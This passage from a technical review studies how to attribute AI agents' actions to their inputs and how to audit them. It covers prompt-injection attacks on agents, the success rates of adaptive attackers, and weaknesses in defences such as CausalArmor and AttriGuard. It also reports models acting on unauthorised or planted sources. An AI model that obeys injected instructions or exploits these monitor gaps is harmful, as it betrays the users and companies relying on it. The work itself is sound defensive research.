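Chen and colleagues attribute the effect of distance to the plausible competing causes that build up between the cause and the action. The following explanation of why the two methods swap places is an inference from how they work. In an ordinary task, the labelled cause is usually the user's request, which comes early. Gradual revealing shows the model this request when it has almost nothing else to go on, so the probability of the action jumps. By the time the agent acts, its own messages and tool calls have repeated much of the request.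 Leave-one-out deletes the request but keeps the repetitions, so the probability hardly falls. When the cause comes immediately before the action, the agent has had no chance to repeat it, so deleting it has its full effect.

This can't be the whole explanation, because leave-one-out also does much better on refusals whose cause lies further back. Gradual revealing rarely ranked the labelled cause of a refusal first, but its MRR of 0.51 implies that the cause came second in about half of the remaining runs, or more. Another component regularly ranked first, possibly one of the earliest in the run. A refusal consists mostly of stock phrases, and almost any opening text makes such phrases more probable than no context does. A tool call, by contrast, contains names and amounts that only the request supplies. Counting which components ranked first in the refusals would test this idea.

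For some unsafe actions, the labels also mark other components that contributed. An attack chain contains the components through which the attack developed, such as messages that set up a pretext, and an execution chain contains the steps by which the agent carried out the unsafe action. The table gives the share of these components that each method placed in its top three:

| Chain | Test suite | Runs | Leave-one-out | Gradual revealing |
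|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | AgentDojo | 30 | **23%** | 0% |
| | Stage | 85 | 21% | **47%** |
| | Canary | 12 | 29% | **63%** |
| Execution | AgentDojo | 94 | **80%** | 42% |
| | Stage | 70 | **64%** | 26% |
| | Canary | 50 | **90%** | 66% |

Leave-one-out is better than gradual revealing at finding the steps that carried out the act in all three suites. Gradual revealing finds more of the build-up in the two Agent3Sigma suites but none of it in AgentDojo, which the explanation above doesn't predict. An investigator who wants to know how an attack took hold, as well as how the agent carried it out, has a reason to run both methods.

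### Two rules that name different steps

The second comparison uses no labels. Mahale ran two rules on his artificial chain, in which a retrieval feeds a tool call and two other steps affect nothing. Shah's rule picks the last step whose effect clearly differs from zero. Mahale's alternative picks the step with the largest total effect, measured with later steps reusing their recorded random numbers.

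In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always chose the tool call. The retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs, so the two rules disagreed in those. In the other eight, the tool call probably happened to reverse the retrieved value. This cancels the retrieval's effect to zero, so the tool call has the largest effect. It should happen in about six of 60 runs, so eight is unsurprising.

The two rules answer different questions, so Mahale doesn't conclude that Shah's is wrong. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became inevitable, which on this chain is the tool call that wrote the result. The shared-randomness effect finds the step whose own action made the difference, which is the retrieval that the tool call acted on. A company running a refund agent could use the first to decide where to put a final approval check and the second to decide which input to correct. More replays wouldn't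 make the two rules agree. Mahale argues that a company reporting an attribution has to say which question it answered, since a reader couldn't tell from the records that EU law requires.

### Agreement on retrieved passages

Retrieval researchers usually score each method against a reference and seldom report how often two methods agree on the same answer. One exception is *MaxShapley*, which compares a method that only reads text with one that removes sources.

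The text-based method splits an answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from these scores without altering any input. The removal method generates a new answer from every possible subset of the sources, has a model judge each answer's quality, and calculates Shapley values from the judgements. The two methods' rankings of the sources had a Kendall's tau above 0.5 on two sets of questions that require several facts, and a lower tau on a set of web searches. Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.5 means the methods put three quarters of all pairs of sources in the same order.

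Part of the remaining gap comes from the removal method. In one example, the judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that a human reader would consider equivalent. Tiny scores for irrelevant sources also lower the correlation, because they create an order among sources that contributed nothing. In one test, setting these scores to zero raised tau by 0.11.

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT, a fast version of leave-one-out, and tested how well it, attention, gradients and text similarity matched ordinary leave-one-out on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They identified the sources with unusually large leave-one-out scores and checked how near the top each method ranked them. For a given amount of computing time, AttriBoT matched leave-one-out better than the other three. It also matched leave-one-out as well as ContextCite did, with a small fraction of the computation.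 AttriBoT was designed to estimate leave-one-out, so this result does little to show whether attention is wrong or just measures something else.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compared a model's citations with the results of leave-one-out, which removes one source at a time. In one example, they asked a small model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of the sources it cited had only a weak influence on the answer, while seven sources it didn't cite changed the output when removed. The figure of seven is less informative than it seems, because they call a source influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, so at least half of the sources normally qualify. The example also doesn't show how often citations and removal disagree, and they turned the removal test off for their full set of 7,405 questions because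 it would have multiplied the computation by about ten.

Abbas and colleagues applied ten methods to the same statements to see which could distinguish an answer taken from the passages from one the model already knew. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results depended mostly on what a method measured:

| What the method measures | Average score |
|---|---|
| How the context changes the probability of the disputed word, usually a date | 0.79 |
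| How the context changes the probability of the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the statement | About chance |

Two methods that compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with different formulas were statistically indistinguishable. Averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal with words the model would have written anyway. Checking only whether the cited passage supported the claim scored 0.53, no better than chance. Even the best signal came mostly from the model's predictions before it was given any passage. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this signal measures what the model had already learned rather than what it used.

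Low agreement also occurs outside language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people often treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. The paper argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. Many of the pairs that researchers compare don't meet these conditions, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

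### Sorting the causes

A disagreement can come from the question or from the measurement:

| Cause of disagreement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | N scores 0.02 by leave-one-out and 0.41 by Shapley value | A clearer question |
| Order | Gradual revealing gives most of the credit to whichever of R and N came first | A clearer question |
| Direct or total effect | On one run of Mahale's chain, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.25 and a total effect of −0.50 | A clearer question |
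| Fixed or regenerated output | One method scores the recorded refund and another counts new refunds | A clearer question |
| Size of the unit | One method scores the whole note and another scores each line | A clearer question, then the same unit for both |
| Interaction | Two messages cause an unsafe action that neither would cause alone | A better method, which removes both, then a decision on how to share the credit |
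| Error | Too few runs, a stand-in model or an inconsistent judge | A better method |

Redundancy causes trouble even when everyone agrees on the definition of influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer that the piece supports, and rarely gives that answer without it. The test generates four new answers without each piece. In the refund case, four runs without N would produce 3.6 refunds on average, so the test would probably label N as not influential, and it would probably label R the same way. The paper acknowledges this and says that its definition measures dependence, not whether the model relied on the information internally.

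How much credit a second sufficient source deserves is a choice, which *MaxShapley* expresses as a number λ between 0 and 1. If R and N each fully support a point, having both is worth 1 + λ, and each source receives (1 + λ)/2. With λ = 0, the second source adds nothing and each gets 0.5, while with λ = 1, it adds as much as the first and each gets 1. Experiments on the model can't determine the right λ. A search engine that pays publishers might choose a higher λ to reward independent confirmation, but that would also reward publishing copies.

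*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. If R and N matter equally, a complete ranking must still put one of them first, and a trivial change to the model can reverse the order. The paper also reports a test for such reversals in attention, using ten copies of a language model with slightly different random noise in the weights. The words of ten sentences were ranked by the attention they received in each copy. For 88 per cent of the 59 pairs of neighbouring words, the order flipped in more than a tenth of the comparisons. Ordinary further training had a much smaller effect, with a flip rate of 14.5 per cent. The paper acknowledges that its impossibility proof doesn't formally cover attention, but the flips are a reason not to read much into small differences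 in an attention ranking.

Fixed and regenerated outputs disagree more predictably. Faizan and Alharthi prove that when a model is confident at each step and always chooses its most probable token, a changed answer implies a substantial change in the underlying probabilities. But the probabilities can also change substantially without changing the answer, so an analyst who compares only the new text can conclude less from an unchanged answer than from a changed one.

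Running the methods more times can often help distinguish disagreement caused by error from disagreement that arises because the methods measure different things. Two estimates of the same quantity should move closer together as the number of runs grows. If the gap stays the same, as it would between Mahale's two rules, the methods are probably measuring different things. But more runs also won't remove a fixed source of error, such as a stand-in model that differs from the agent's own. It helps to repeat each method on the same case first, because a method whose results vary between repeats can't agree reliably with another.

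### What the reference labels reward

When two methods disagree, researchers usually decide between them with reference labels. These labels rarely come from knowledge of what influenced the model.

In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, a language model proposes the labels, a program checks their format, and a model reviews them against written definitions. The paper also reports human review. Anyone who reads a transcript this way picks the cause that best fits the story, as a judge model does. The labels in A3Bench share this limit.

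The benchmark also requires exactly one primary cause per run, to keep the labels consistent. For the refund, an annotator would have to choose between R and N, although either was enough. A method that put the other one first would lose a point for a correct result. In one published example, the agent completes the user's task despite an instruction planted by an attacker. The benchmark labels the user's request as the cause and the planted text as a distraction. That label is sensible, but if the request is usually the labelled cause in ordinary tasks, a method that favours early components has an advantage. This convention may explain some of gradual revealing's 25-point lead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

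People who label causes by hand sometimes think a model answered from memory when it used a passage it was given. Abbas and colleagues gave three annotators 120 answers from their test with planted false dates, without showing them the automatic labels. Where the annotators reached a majority, it agreed with the automatic label in 83 per cent of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the model had used the passage and the annotators thought it had answered from memory. In 15 of those, the model had reported the false date while objecting that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people read a plainly false answer as the model's own error, even when it repeats a passage.

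Labels from an experiment depend on its design. When Abbas and colleagues moved the dates by two to five years, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6 per cent of cases. When they moved the dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3 per cent, perhaps because a wildly wrong date is easier to reject. The rate varies with the size of the change, so neither figure is the true rate at which the model ignores its sources.

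Incomplete labels can also change which system looks best. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems that answer questions about long documents and cite passages. The original scoring accepted only the passages that annotators had marked, and the rescoring also gave credit for other passages that stated the same fact. The change reversed 11 per cent of the pairwise rankings among the 65 most competitive systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th.

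Some benchmarks try to avoid human judgement by masking parts of a document and labelling the parts whose loss affects the answer. This favours removal methods, because the labels come from the same operation. Yuan and colleagues also found that a benchmark built this way contains too few questions whose facts appear in several places. Single removals fail on those questions, so leave-one-out will look better on such a benchmark than on ordinary documents.

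The best method may depend on whether methods are compared against human labels or against removal. In *MaxShapley*, two people marked the relevant sources for 295 questions. On two of the three sets of questions, the text-based approximation matched their labels better than the full removal calculation it was meant to approximate. The judge's inconsistency may partly explain this. But the annotators marked relevance, which *MaxShapley* calls a related but distinct concept, and scoring support for each point is closer to judging relevance than measuring the effect of a deletion is.

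An artificial system avoids these problems because its builder knows every connection in it, but the builder still has to choose a question. Mahale knew exactly how his four steps interacted, and two reasonable rules still selected different steps.

### An experiment that nobody has run

Companies already have software that records their agents' runs and highlights certain steps. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether the highlighted steps caused the agent's decision. He published the full plan without results, because he didn't have access to a live system that made regulated decisions.

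The plan is to rank the steps of each run by how long they took, by how many tokens they produced, and by whether they were the final action, all of which existing tools do, and to compare each ranking with a causal one based on total effects with shared randomness. Mahale had also intended to rank steps by how recent they were, but dropped this when he couldn't find a tool that did it.

He made four predictions. The second is the main test, and he treats the other three as exploratory:

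- The rankings will agree poorly, with a Kendall's tau clearly below 0.5.
- Among steps of equal causal rank, the tools will still favour some because they are recent or long.
- In some decisions, the tools will rank the most important step as negligible.
- The tools will most often miss steps that act through later ones.

Mahale had planned to test the last prediction using the percentage of influence that was mediated, until he saw that opposing effects make that percentage misleading.

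The plan deliberately leaves several numbers open. The researcher first replays runs with nothing changed and measures how much the results vary. A fixed rule then sets how many decisions to study, and the researcher drops any decision that doesn't replay reliably. Mahale also removed a safeguard of his own that would have treated very strong statistical results as a sign of a faulty model. In a test with no such fault, the statistic grew from 19.5 with 100 decisions to 86.0 with 1,600, so a limit of 40 would have rejected sound results only because the study was large.

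The causal ranking is the weakest part of the design. On Mahale's own chain, the shared-randomness effect scored the decisive retrieval zero in about one run in ten, so a tool that correctly ranked that step highly in those runs would be marked wrong. The calculation also requires random numbers that match across diverging runs, which Mahale has tried only on artificial probabilities. Because the three rankings use only timing, length and position, even a clear result would not show how well attention, citations or judge models identify causes.

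## Testing whether an influence was permitted

The methods so far estimate whether an input affected a decision, not whether the policy permitted that influence. As before, suppose the delivery company's policy accepts late delivery as grounds for a refund but not customer ratings, so the agent may use the tracking record R but not the note N. With both in the context, the refund is correct and hardly depends on N. But if the tracking lookup had failed, N would probably have led to a refund by itself. R therefore hides how readily the agent acts on a source that the policy bars, and checking only whether the refund was correct won't reveal it.

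Conversely, an input can have a strong influence that is proper. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, but the tool has no authority to change the recipient the user chose. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes the same distinction between using information to carry out what a user has authorised and using it to extend that authority, for example by adding a second recipient.

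The text alone may not show whether its source has authority. In an example from *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle authorisation, a user asks an agent to read a memo and complete the action items in it. The agent should complete them only if the memo comes from an authenticated author. If the software doesn't pass the author's authentication status to the model, the model can't distinguish an authenticated memo from an unauthenticated one with the same text.

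### A label for each part of an action

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents depend on sources that lack authority. In its main example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent's context contains her address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory, and an untrusted note that names someone else. The agent may choose the right address when the directory result is present, but rely on the memory or the note when it is missing.

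A3Bench asks which policy an action rests on. Liao and colleagues ask whether sources with no authority also affect it, and they label every input separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. An input is valid if it has the authority to settle that choice and supports the correct answer. It is invalid if it lacks the authority and offers a competing answer. Nearly everything else is neutral. For the email, these rules give:

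| Input | Choice of tool (send email) | Recipient (Alice's address) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Valid | Valid |
| The directory result | Neutral | Valid |
| The old address | Neutral | Invalid |
| The untrusted note | Neutral | Invalid |

"Invalid" is therefore narrower than "not permitted". In the refund case, N would be neutral because it favours the same action as R, so a company that looked only for invalid inputs would miss N.

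Liao and colleagues applied the labels to 450 tasks. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted the rest from two existing benchmarks. Each task has eight inputs that an analyst can remove and three targets, which are the choice of tool and the two arguments to fill in. Labeling every input for every target gives 10,800 labels across 1,350 targets.

### Changing only the stated source

In the main test, Liao and colleagues add one claim to the context and vary its stated source, keeping the claim's wording, its position and the rest of the context the same. In one task, the correct action is to exchange some items. They add a claim that the agent should cancel the order instead, marked once as coming from a trusted, current source and once as coming from an untrusted, external one. They repeat this with a claim that supports the exchange.

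They measure the model's support for the correct answer by adding up the log-odds of its tokens:

v = Σ [ log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ) ]

where qₜ is the probability of token t given the context and the tokens before it. Averaged over four open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the added claims changed this score as follows:

| Added claim | Marked as trusted | Marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct answer | +0.448 | −0.052 |
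| Competes with it | −2.079 | −1.098 |

The stated source affected the models' answers, but a competing claim from an untrusted source still had about half the effect of one from a trusted source. For a single-token answer with probability 0.92, a fall of 2.079 in log-odds (trusted source) would lower the probability to 0.59, and a fall of 1.098 (untrusted source) would lower it to 0.79.

Liao and colleagues also had five models generate the actions. Changing the stated source of a competing claim changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for a supporting claim. These figures measure how often the source label made a difference, not how often a model followed an untrusted source. A model that ignored the labels and accepted every claim would score zero. Most of the changes were improvements. When the label on a competing claim changed from trusted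 to untrusted, 4.0 per cent of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2 per cent from right to wrong. However, the scoring treats the original answer as correct even when a trusted claim might be a good reason to change it, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable.

The error rates are more direct evidence of unauthorised influence. The models made errors in 6.7 per cent of cases with no added claim, and in 9.5 per cent when the researchers added a competing claim marked as untrusted. The rate rose in four of the five models. These prompts all included a rule about which sources could settle the answer. Without the rule, the error rate with the untrusted claim was 14.9 per cent. The rule helped Mistral Small far more than the other models, lowering its error rate from 20.8 to 2.7 per cent, and made no clear difference to DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Telling a model to disregard a source is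 therefore much weaker than excluding the source by its label.

Another experiment by Liao and colleagues is closer to the refund case, because the unauthorised source agrees with the authorised one. They removed a valid input from each task, and two models then gave wrong answers for 58.7 per cent of the targets. Restoring the input lowered this to 6.1 per cent. Presenting the same information as an external note with no authority lowered it to 7.7 per cent, so the models used the unauthorised note almost as readily as the original. In many of these tasks, the note may have been the only place to find the answer, so an agent that can stop and ask a person might behave differently.

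### Full, mixed and clean contexts

Liao and colleagues also tested what happens when valid evidence disappears. For each valid input, they compared three contexts:

- The **full** context contains everything.
- The **mixed** context lacks that one valid input.
- The **clean** context lacks that valid input and every invalid one.

In one task, a user authorises two bags for a flight, but the agent's memory contains an old preference for four. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose two bags with the full context. It chose four when the authorisation was missing, and two again when both the authorisation and the old preference were missing.

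This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons across four models (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 3.0). It suggests that the invalid inputs had an influence that the valid input normally hid.

The pattern doesn't identify which invalid input was responsible, because the clean context removes all of them. In the email example, the clean context would lack both the old address and the untrusted note. If the error went away, either one could have caused it, or the error might have required both. Deleting them one at a time would distinguish some of these cases. It wouldn't help if both named the same wrong recipient, because either one alone would be enough to cause the error.

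Removing the invalid inputs also didn't make the answers more accurate overall, at least for Qwen3-4B, the one model with detailed figures. With the simplest of three prompts, its error rate was 2.7 per cent in the full context, 27.4 per cent in the mixed one and 27.3 per cent in the clean one. Removing the invalid inputs therefore made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. The model's answers differed between the mixed and clean contexts in 24.4 per cent of comparisons, and in most of these both answers must have been wrong. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced contexts may not contain enough information to determine the answer, in which case the model is partly guessing.

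They also scored the correct answer under all 256 subsets of the eight inputs to find which combinations mattered. Averaged over the subsets, invalid inputs were slightly more involved in the strongest interactions than chance would predict, but this excess disappeared when nearly all the inputs were present. Invalid inputs were also less involved than other inputs that played the same role in the decision, so the analysis may have detected competing content rather than missing authority.

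All these results depend on the labels, which people didn't always agree on. Three outside annotators relabelled 300 of the targets, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on just whether an input was invalid was 0.63. Their consensus differed from the original labels about one time in five, and Liao and colleagues did not rebuild the mixed and clean contexts with the new labels. Before running such an audit, a company should write down which sources may settle which decisions, in enough detail that two reviewers would usually agree.

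The rates also don't estimate how often deployed agents depend on sources without authority, because Liao and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised sources in every task. They wrote the source of each claim next to it in plain text, but a real agent may have to infer the source from the tool or memory store that returned the text.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

To stop prompt injection, some systems use a removal test while the agent is running to decide whether a proposed tool call may go ahead. They test whether the call comes mainly from the user's request or from untrusted text, and treat untrusted text as a warning sign if it is the main source.

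Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply leave-one-out whenever an agent is about to do something with serious consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment. A smaller model computes how much the call's log-probability falls without the user's request, and how much it falls without each piece of untrusted text. The system divides both by the number of tokens in the call. With Δ(U) for the request and Δ(S) for a piece of untrusted text, it flags the text if

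Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

The default is τ = 0, so the system flags any text that supports the call more than the request does. A larger τ makes the system stricter. If it flags nothing, the call runs as proposed. Otherwise another model rewrites the flagged text to remove any instructions, and the agent decides again. The system also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that text, because an instruction can persist in that reasoning, as Macar and colleagues found with hints.

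Kim, Parmar and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on AgentDojo against three kinds of attack:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CausalArmor | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CausalArmor | Time on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 times |
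| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 times |

CausalArmor stopped nearly all the attacks and added less than a third to the running time. Kim, Parmar and colleagues describe it as preserving the agents' usefulness, but the two stronger models completed 6 or 7 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. In a harder test, where the attacker could adapt to the conversation, the attack success rate fell from 88.9 to 3.7 per cent. Like any leave-one-out test, CausalArmor can underrate the influence of redundant pieces of text, and Kim, Parmar and colleagues suggest testing groups of them in future work.

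Deleting text also removes facts that the agent legitimately needs, such as Alice's account number. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, weaken the untrusted text instead. For every proposed call:

1. A model rewrites the tool results so that they keep their facts but read as neutral description rather than as instructions.
2. The agent chooses its next action again from the rewritten results, with its earlier actions unchanged.
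3. If the same call appears, the system runs the original call. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.
4. If the call doesn't survive, the system blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The rewritten text is used only for the test. When He and colleagues had an agent work from it directly, the agent completed 62 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 71 per cent under the normal arrangement.

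No attack from a fixed set succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo. When attackers could adapt to the defence, they succeeded in 6.6 per cent of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8 per cent with Llama 3.3, while the other defences tested let through 25 to 82 per cent. AttriGuard roughly doubles token use and triples the running time. It also makes more mistakes on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. On travel bookings, which can take up to 18 calls, Llama completed about 20 per cent fewer tasks.

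He and colleagues left out cases where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in the untrusted text, as in "complete the to-do list in this file". The memo in *SudoBench* is one such case. The text is supposed to determine what the agent does, so a test of influence can't show whether the agent should obey it, and deciding that requires knowing who wrote the file.

### When a proper action looks like an attack

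Ahad and colleagues tested whether these systems can distinguish influence from permission. They wrote 24 cases in which the user authorises an action, such as the transfer to Alice, and varied only whether a necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They also wrote a version of each case with an unauthorised action, such as a transfer to someone else. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they rebuilt its score from the published description.

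Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did. Unauthorised actions still looked more like attacks overall, so the score contains information about attacks. But a threshold lenient enough to pass every authorised action would miss most of the unauthorised ones.

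AttriGuard did no better on these cases. It blocked 47.1 per cent of the authorised calls and 36.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The order of its checks caused this result. Calls that survived the rerun skipped the later review, and these made up 57.5 per cent of the unauthorised calls, compared with 29.2 per cent of the authorised ones. The review blocked about 85 per cent of the unauthorised calls that reached it and two thirds of the authorised ones.

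In these constructed cases, Ahad and colleagues supplied the actions. When they let agents act freely on 14 tasks with conflicting external text, AttriGuard lowered the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3 to 2.9 per cent. AttriGuard can therefore be a useful defence, even though passing its test doesn't show that a call was permitted.

Both systems also treat the user's request as the source of authority. In the refund case, the authority comes from the company's policy, and the customer only asked about a parcel. A refund that the policy supports could look suspicious because the request does little to explain it. N has a low leave-one-out score, so it would attract little attention.

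*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes SARA, a system that treats influence only as a reason for closer checking. If a tool result contains something that could prompt an action, SARA keeps a record of it for the rest of the task. A separate check then decides whether the user's goal and the results of earlier authorised calls support each proposed call and its arguments. At most 0.63 per cent of attacks succeeded in the four main tests. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which untrusted text may supply a value but gains no authority over any other part of the action.

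For the refund, such a check could use the company's policy instead of the user's goal. It would allow the payment because R provides a reason that the policy accepts. It would also allow the payment if the agent had ignored R and granted the refund because of N, since the check tests whether the action is justified, not whether the agent took it for a permitted reason.

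## What each method can prove in an accountability audit

A company can show that a refund was justified without showing why the agent granted it. Similar gaps appear whenever an auditor turns a measurement into a statement about a decision. Suppose the delivery company's auditor wants to report on the note N, which praises refunds, and the tracking record R, which shows that the parcel was late:

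| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Tempting evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not use N | Exclusion, with a log of everything that reached the model | A leave-one-out score of zero, or an answer that doesn't cite N |
| N made a difference | A removal test or replay, with its uncertainty | High attention on N, or a judge model's explanation |
| The refund amount came from R | Provenance that follows the amount from R into the payment | The same amount appearing in R |
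| R was a proper basis | A permission test against the policy in force that day | A large influence of R, or a correct refund |

### Showing that the agent did not use an input

If N never reached the model, it can't have influenced the refund through the context, but the company still has to prove that N was kept out. A list of retrieved documents doesn't prove this, because the software may add memories, summaries and earlier messages after the search. A record that the filter was on doesn't prove it either, since N may have been mislabeled.

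The auditor needs the exact text of every model call in the run. This includes calls to any other model that chose or summarised passages, because N could have reached the agent through that model's output. The auditor also needs provenance records to look for copies of N in the agent's memory. With these records, the auditor can report that neither N nor any known copy of it reached a model during the run. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent ignores customer ratings, because it may have learned to use them in training.

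A leave-one-out score of zero can't replace this evidence, because R can mask N's influence. Replay can also give a score of zero to a step that mattered if its effects cancel out. The auditor can report only that removing N made no measurable difference while R was present.

An instruction to ignore N is also weak evidence, because such a rule only partly protected the models that Liao and colleagues tested.

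### Showing that an input made a difference

A removal test supports a claim about a difference only if the auditor reports what they removed, what they replaced it with, whether the agent could act again, and how many runs there were. Suppose the auditor runs the refund agent 100 times with N and 100 times without it, and gets refunds in 92 and 90 runs respectively. The difference is 2 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about −6 to +10, so the result can't show whether N made a difference. With 3,200 runs under each condition and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.6 to 3.4 points. The auditor could then report a small effect and rule out one of 5 points or more.

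A customer or a court may want to know about one refund in particular. Would the agent have granted it without N? Refund rates can only narrow this down. Imagine pairing each run that includes N with a run that is the same except for N. The refund rates are 92 and 90 per cent, so in at least 2 per cent of the pairs the agent must grant a refund with N and refuse one without it. In at most 10 per cent of the pairs can this happen, because the agent refuses only 10 per cent of the time without N. The agent grants a refund in 92 per cent of the runs with N, so the share of those refunds that depended on N is between

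0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2% and 0.10 / 0.92 ≈ 11%

If the tracking lookup had failed and left the agent with only N, the same calculation would give between 89 and 100 per cent. The auditor could then say that the refund very probably depended on N.

Attention scores and judge models can help an auditor decide which inputs to test. They don't show what would have happened without those inputs.

### Showing where a value came from

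Suppose the agent refunds a delivery charge of €6.90, a figure that appears in both R and the refund policy. A text search finds two possible sources. If the software copied the amount from R into the payment call, as FIDES can with its variables, the log shows that it came from R. If the model wrote the amount itself, the log shows only that the model had read both documents.

Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of how researchers record agent runs. Software can directly record which items a step used and what the step produced, but whether a particular item shaped a tool call's arguments is always an inference that needs support from a removal test, a replay or a similar method.

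The auditor could test the inference by changing the charge in R to €7.40 and running the payment step again. A refund of €7.40 would suggest that the amount came from R, while €6.90 would suggest that it came from the policy or another source. However, R would no longer match the policy, and a system may behave differently when its inputs look altered.

### Showing that the basis was proper

Whether R was a proper basis for the refund depends on the policy that applied that day, so the company has to keep dated versions of its policies. The auditor then checks each part of the action against the right version. For example, late delivery might justify refunding the delivery charge but not the goods.

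A successful check shows that R justified the refund, but not that the agent granted it because of R. Removal tests can't show that either, because they give R and N the same score. A company that wants to say its agent relied only on proper grounds has to keep improper ones out of the context before the agent decides.

### What an auditor can run

The available tests depend on what the company and its model provider will share:

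| Access | What the auditor can run | What the auditor can't run |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Checks of exclusion and permission, tracing of values that software copied, judge models and stand-in models | Any test of how the original model responds to a changed input |
| Records and queries to the same model | Removal tests and replays that count outcomes, and log-probabilities if the provider supplies them | Tests that need attention weights, gradients or the model's random numbers |
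| Records and the model's weights | All the tests above, plus attention, gradients and shared randomness if the company recorded the random numbers | Replays that depend on outside data nobody saved |

If the records are complete, an auditor doesn't need to run any model to check the claim that a particular input never reached the agent's model. To check the claim that the input affected a decision, the auditor needs access to the model, unless the company tested this itself and kept the results.

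Liu and colleagues designed their attribution system for auditors who have only the record. They note that even a correct action may need an audit, because its history can reveal unnecessary tool calls or a policy the agent failed to follow. Their system took about 30 per cent less time than the fastest commercial model they compared it with. It named the wrong source for about one question in three, so it is better suited to choosing runs for closer examination than to proving where an action came from.

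When a provider retires a model, removal tests and replays of past decisions become impossible unless someone has kept the weights. An auditor can give the old context to a newer model, but the result shows only how the newer model responds. The auditor can still check exclusion and permission, because those checks use only the records.

Saved weights don't guarantee an exact replay either, which according to Mahale also requires the same hardware and software as the original run.

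A company that expects challenges can avoid much of this by testing important decisions while the model is still available. The refund case has only four combinations of R and N. If the decision is a single action without prior reasoning, computing its log-probability under all four takes one short pass through the model for each. The company could store the results with the record of the run.

### Whether the record can be trusted

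All of these checks depend on an accurate record. Wang and colleagues sort the links in a trace by origin. The agent's software creates some links as it runs, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares some itself, as when it cites a source. They consider declared links the weakest. An agent's written reasoning belongs in this group because it is text the model produced, not an observation of how the model reached its decision.

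One trace often contains different kinds of links. An auditor who reads "refund ← N" needs to know whether the software logged that N was in the context, a judge model identified N as the cause, or the agent said it had relied on N. Wang and colleagues advise against reporting a single accuracy figure for a trace that mixes these links.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish three levels of protection against later changes. A trace may be an ordinary log, tamper-evident, or attested, meaning that there is independent evidence of how it was produced. They found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. A reader therefore has to trust whoever holds the trace, which is a problem if that is the company under audit. They chose the 71 works in their survey by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed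 systems with better protection.

One common way to make a log tamper-evident uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. The software computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone later deletes N from the recorded search results, the code for that entry changes, and so does every code after it. The company could recompute all the codes to hide the change, so it has to give the latest code to an outsider at the time of the run.

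This shows that nobody altered the log afterwards, but not that the log was complete. If the software passed N to the model and failed to record it, the log would look the same as one from a run that excluded N. Attestation can help. For example, secure hardware could sign a statement that a particular program produced the log, and an auditor could inspect that program to see whether it records every model call.

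Replays need the same protection, because Wang and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can target the saved states from which agents resume. If someone has altered the saved state, the replay may produce convincing results for a run that never happened.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

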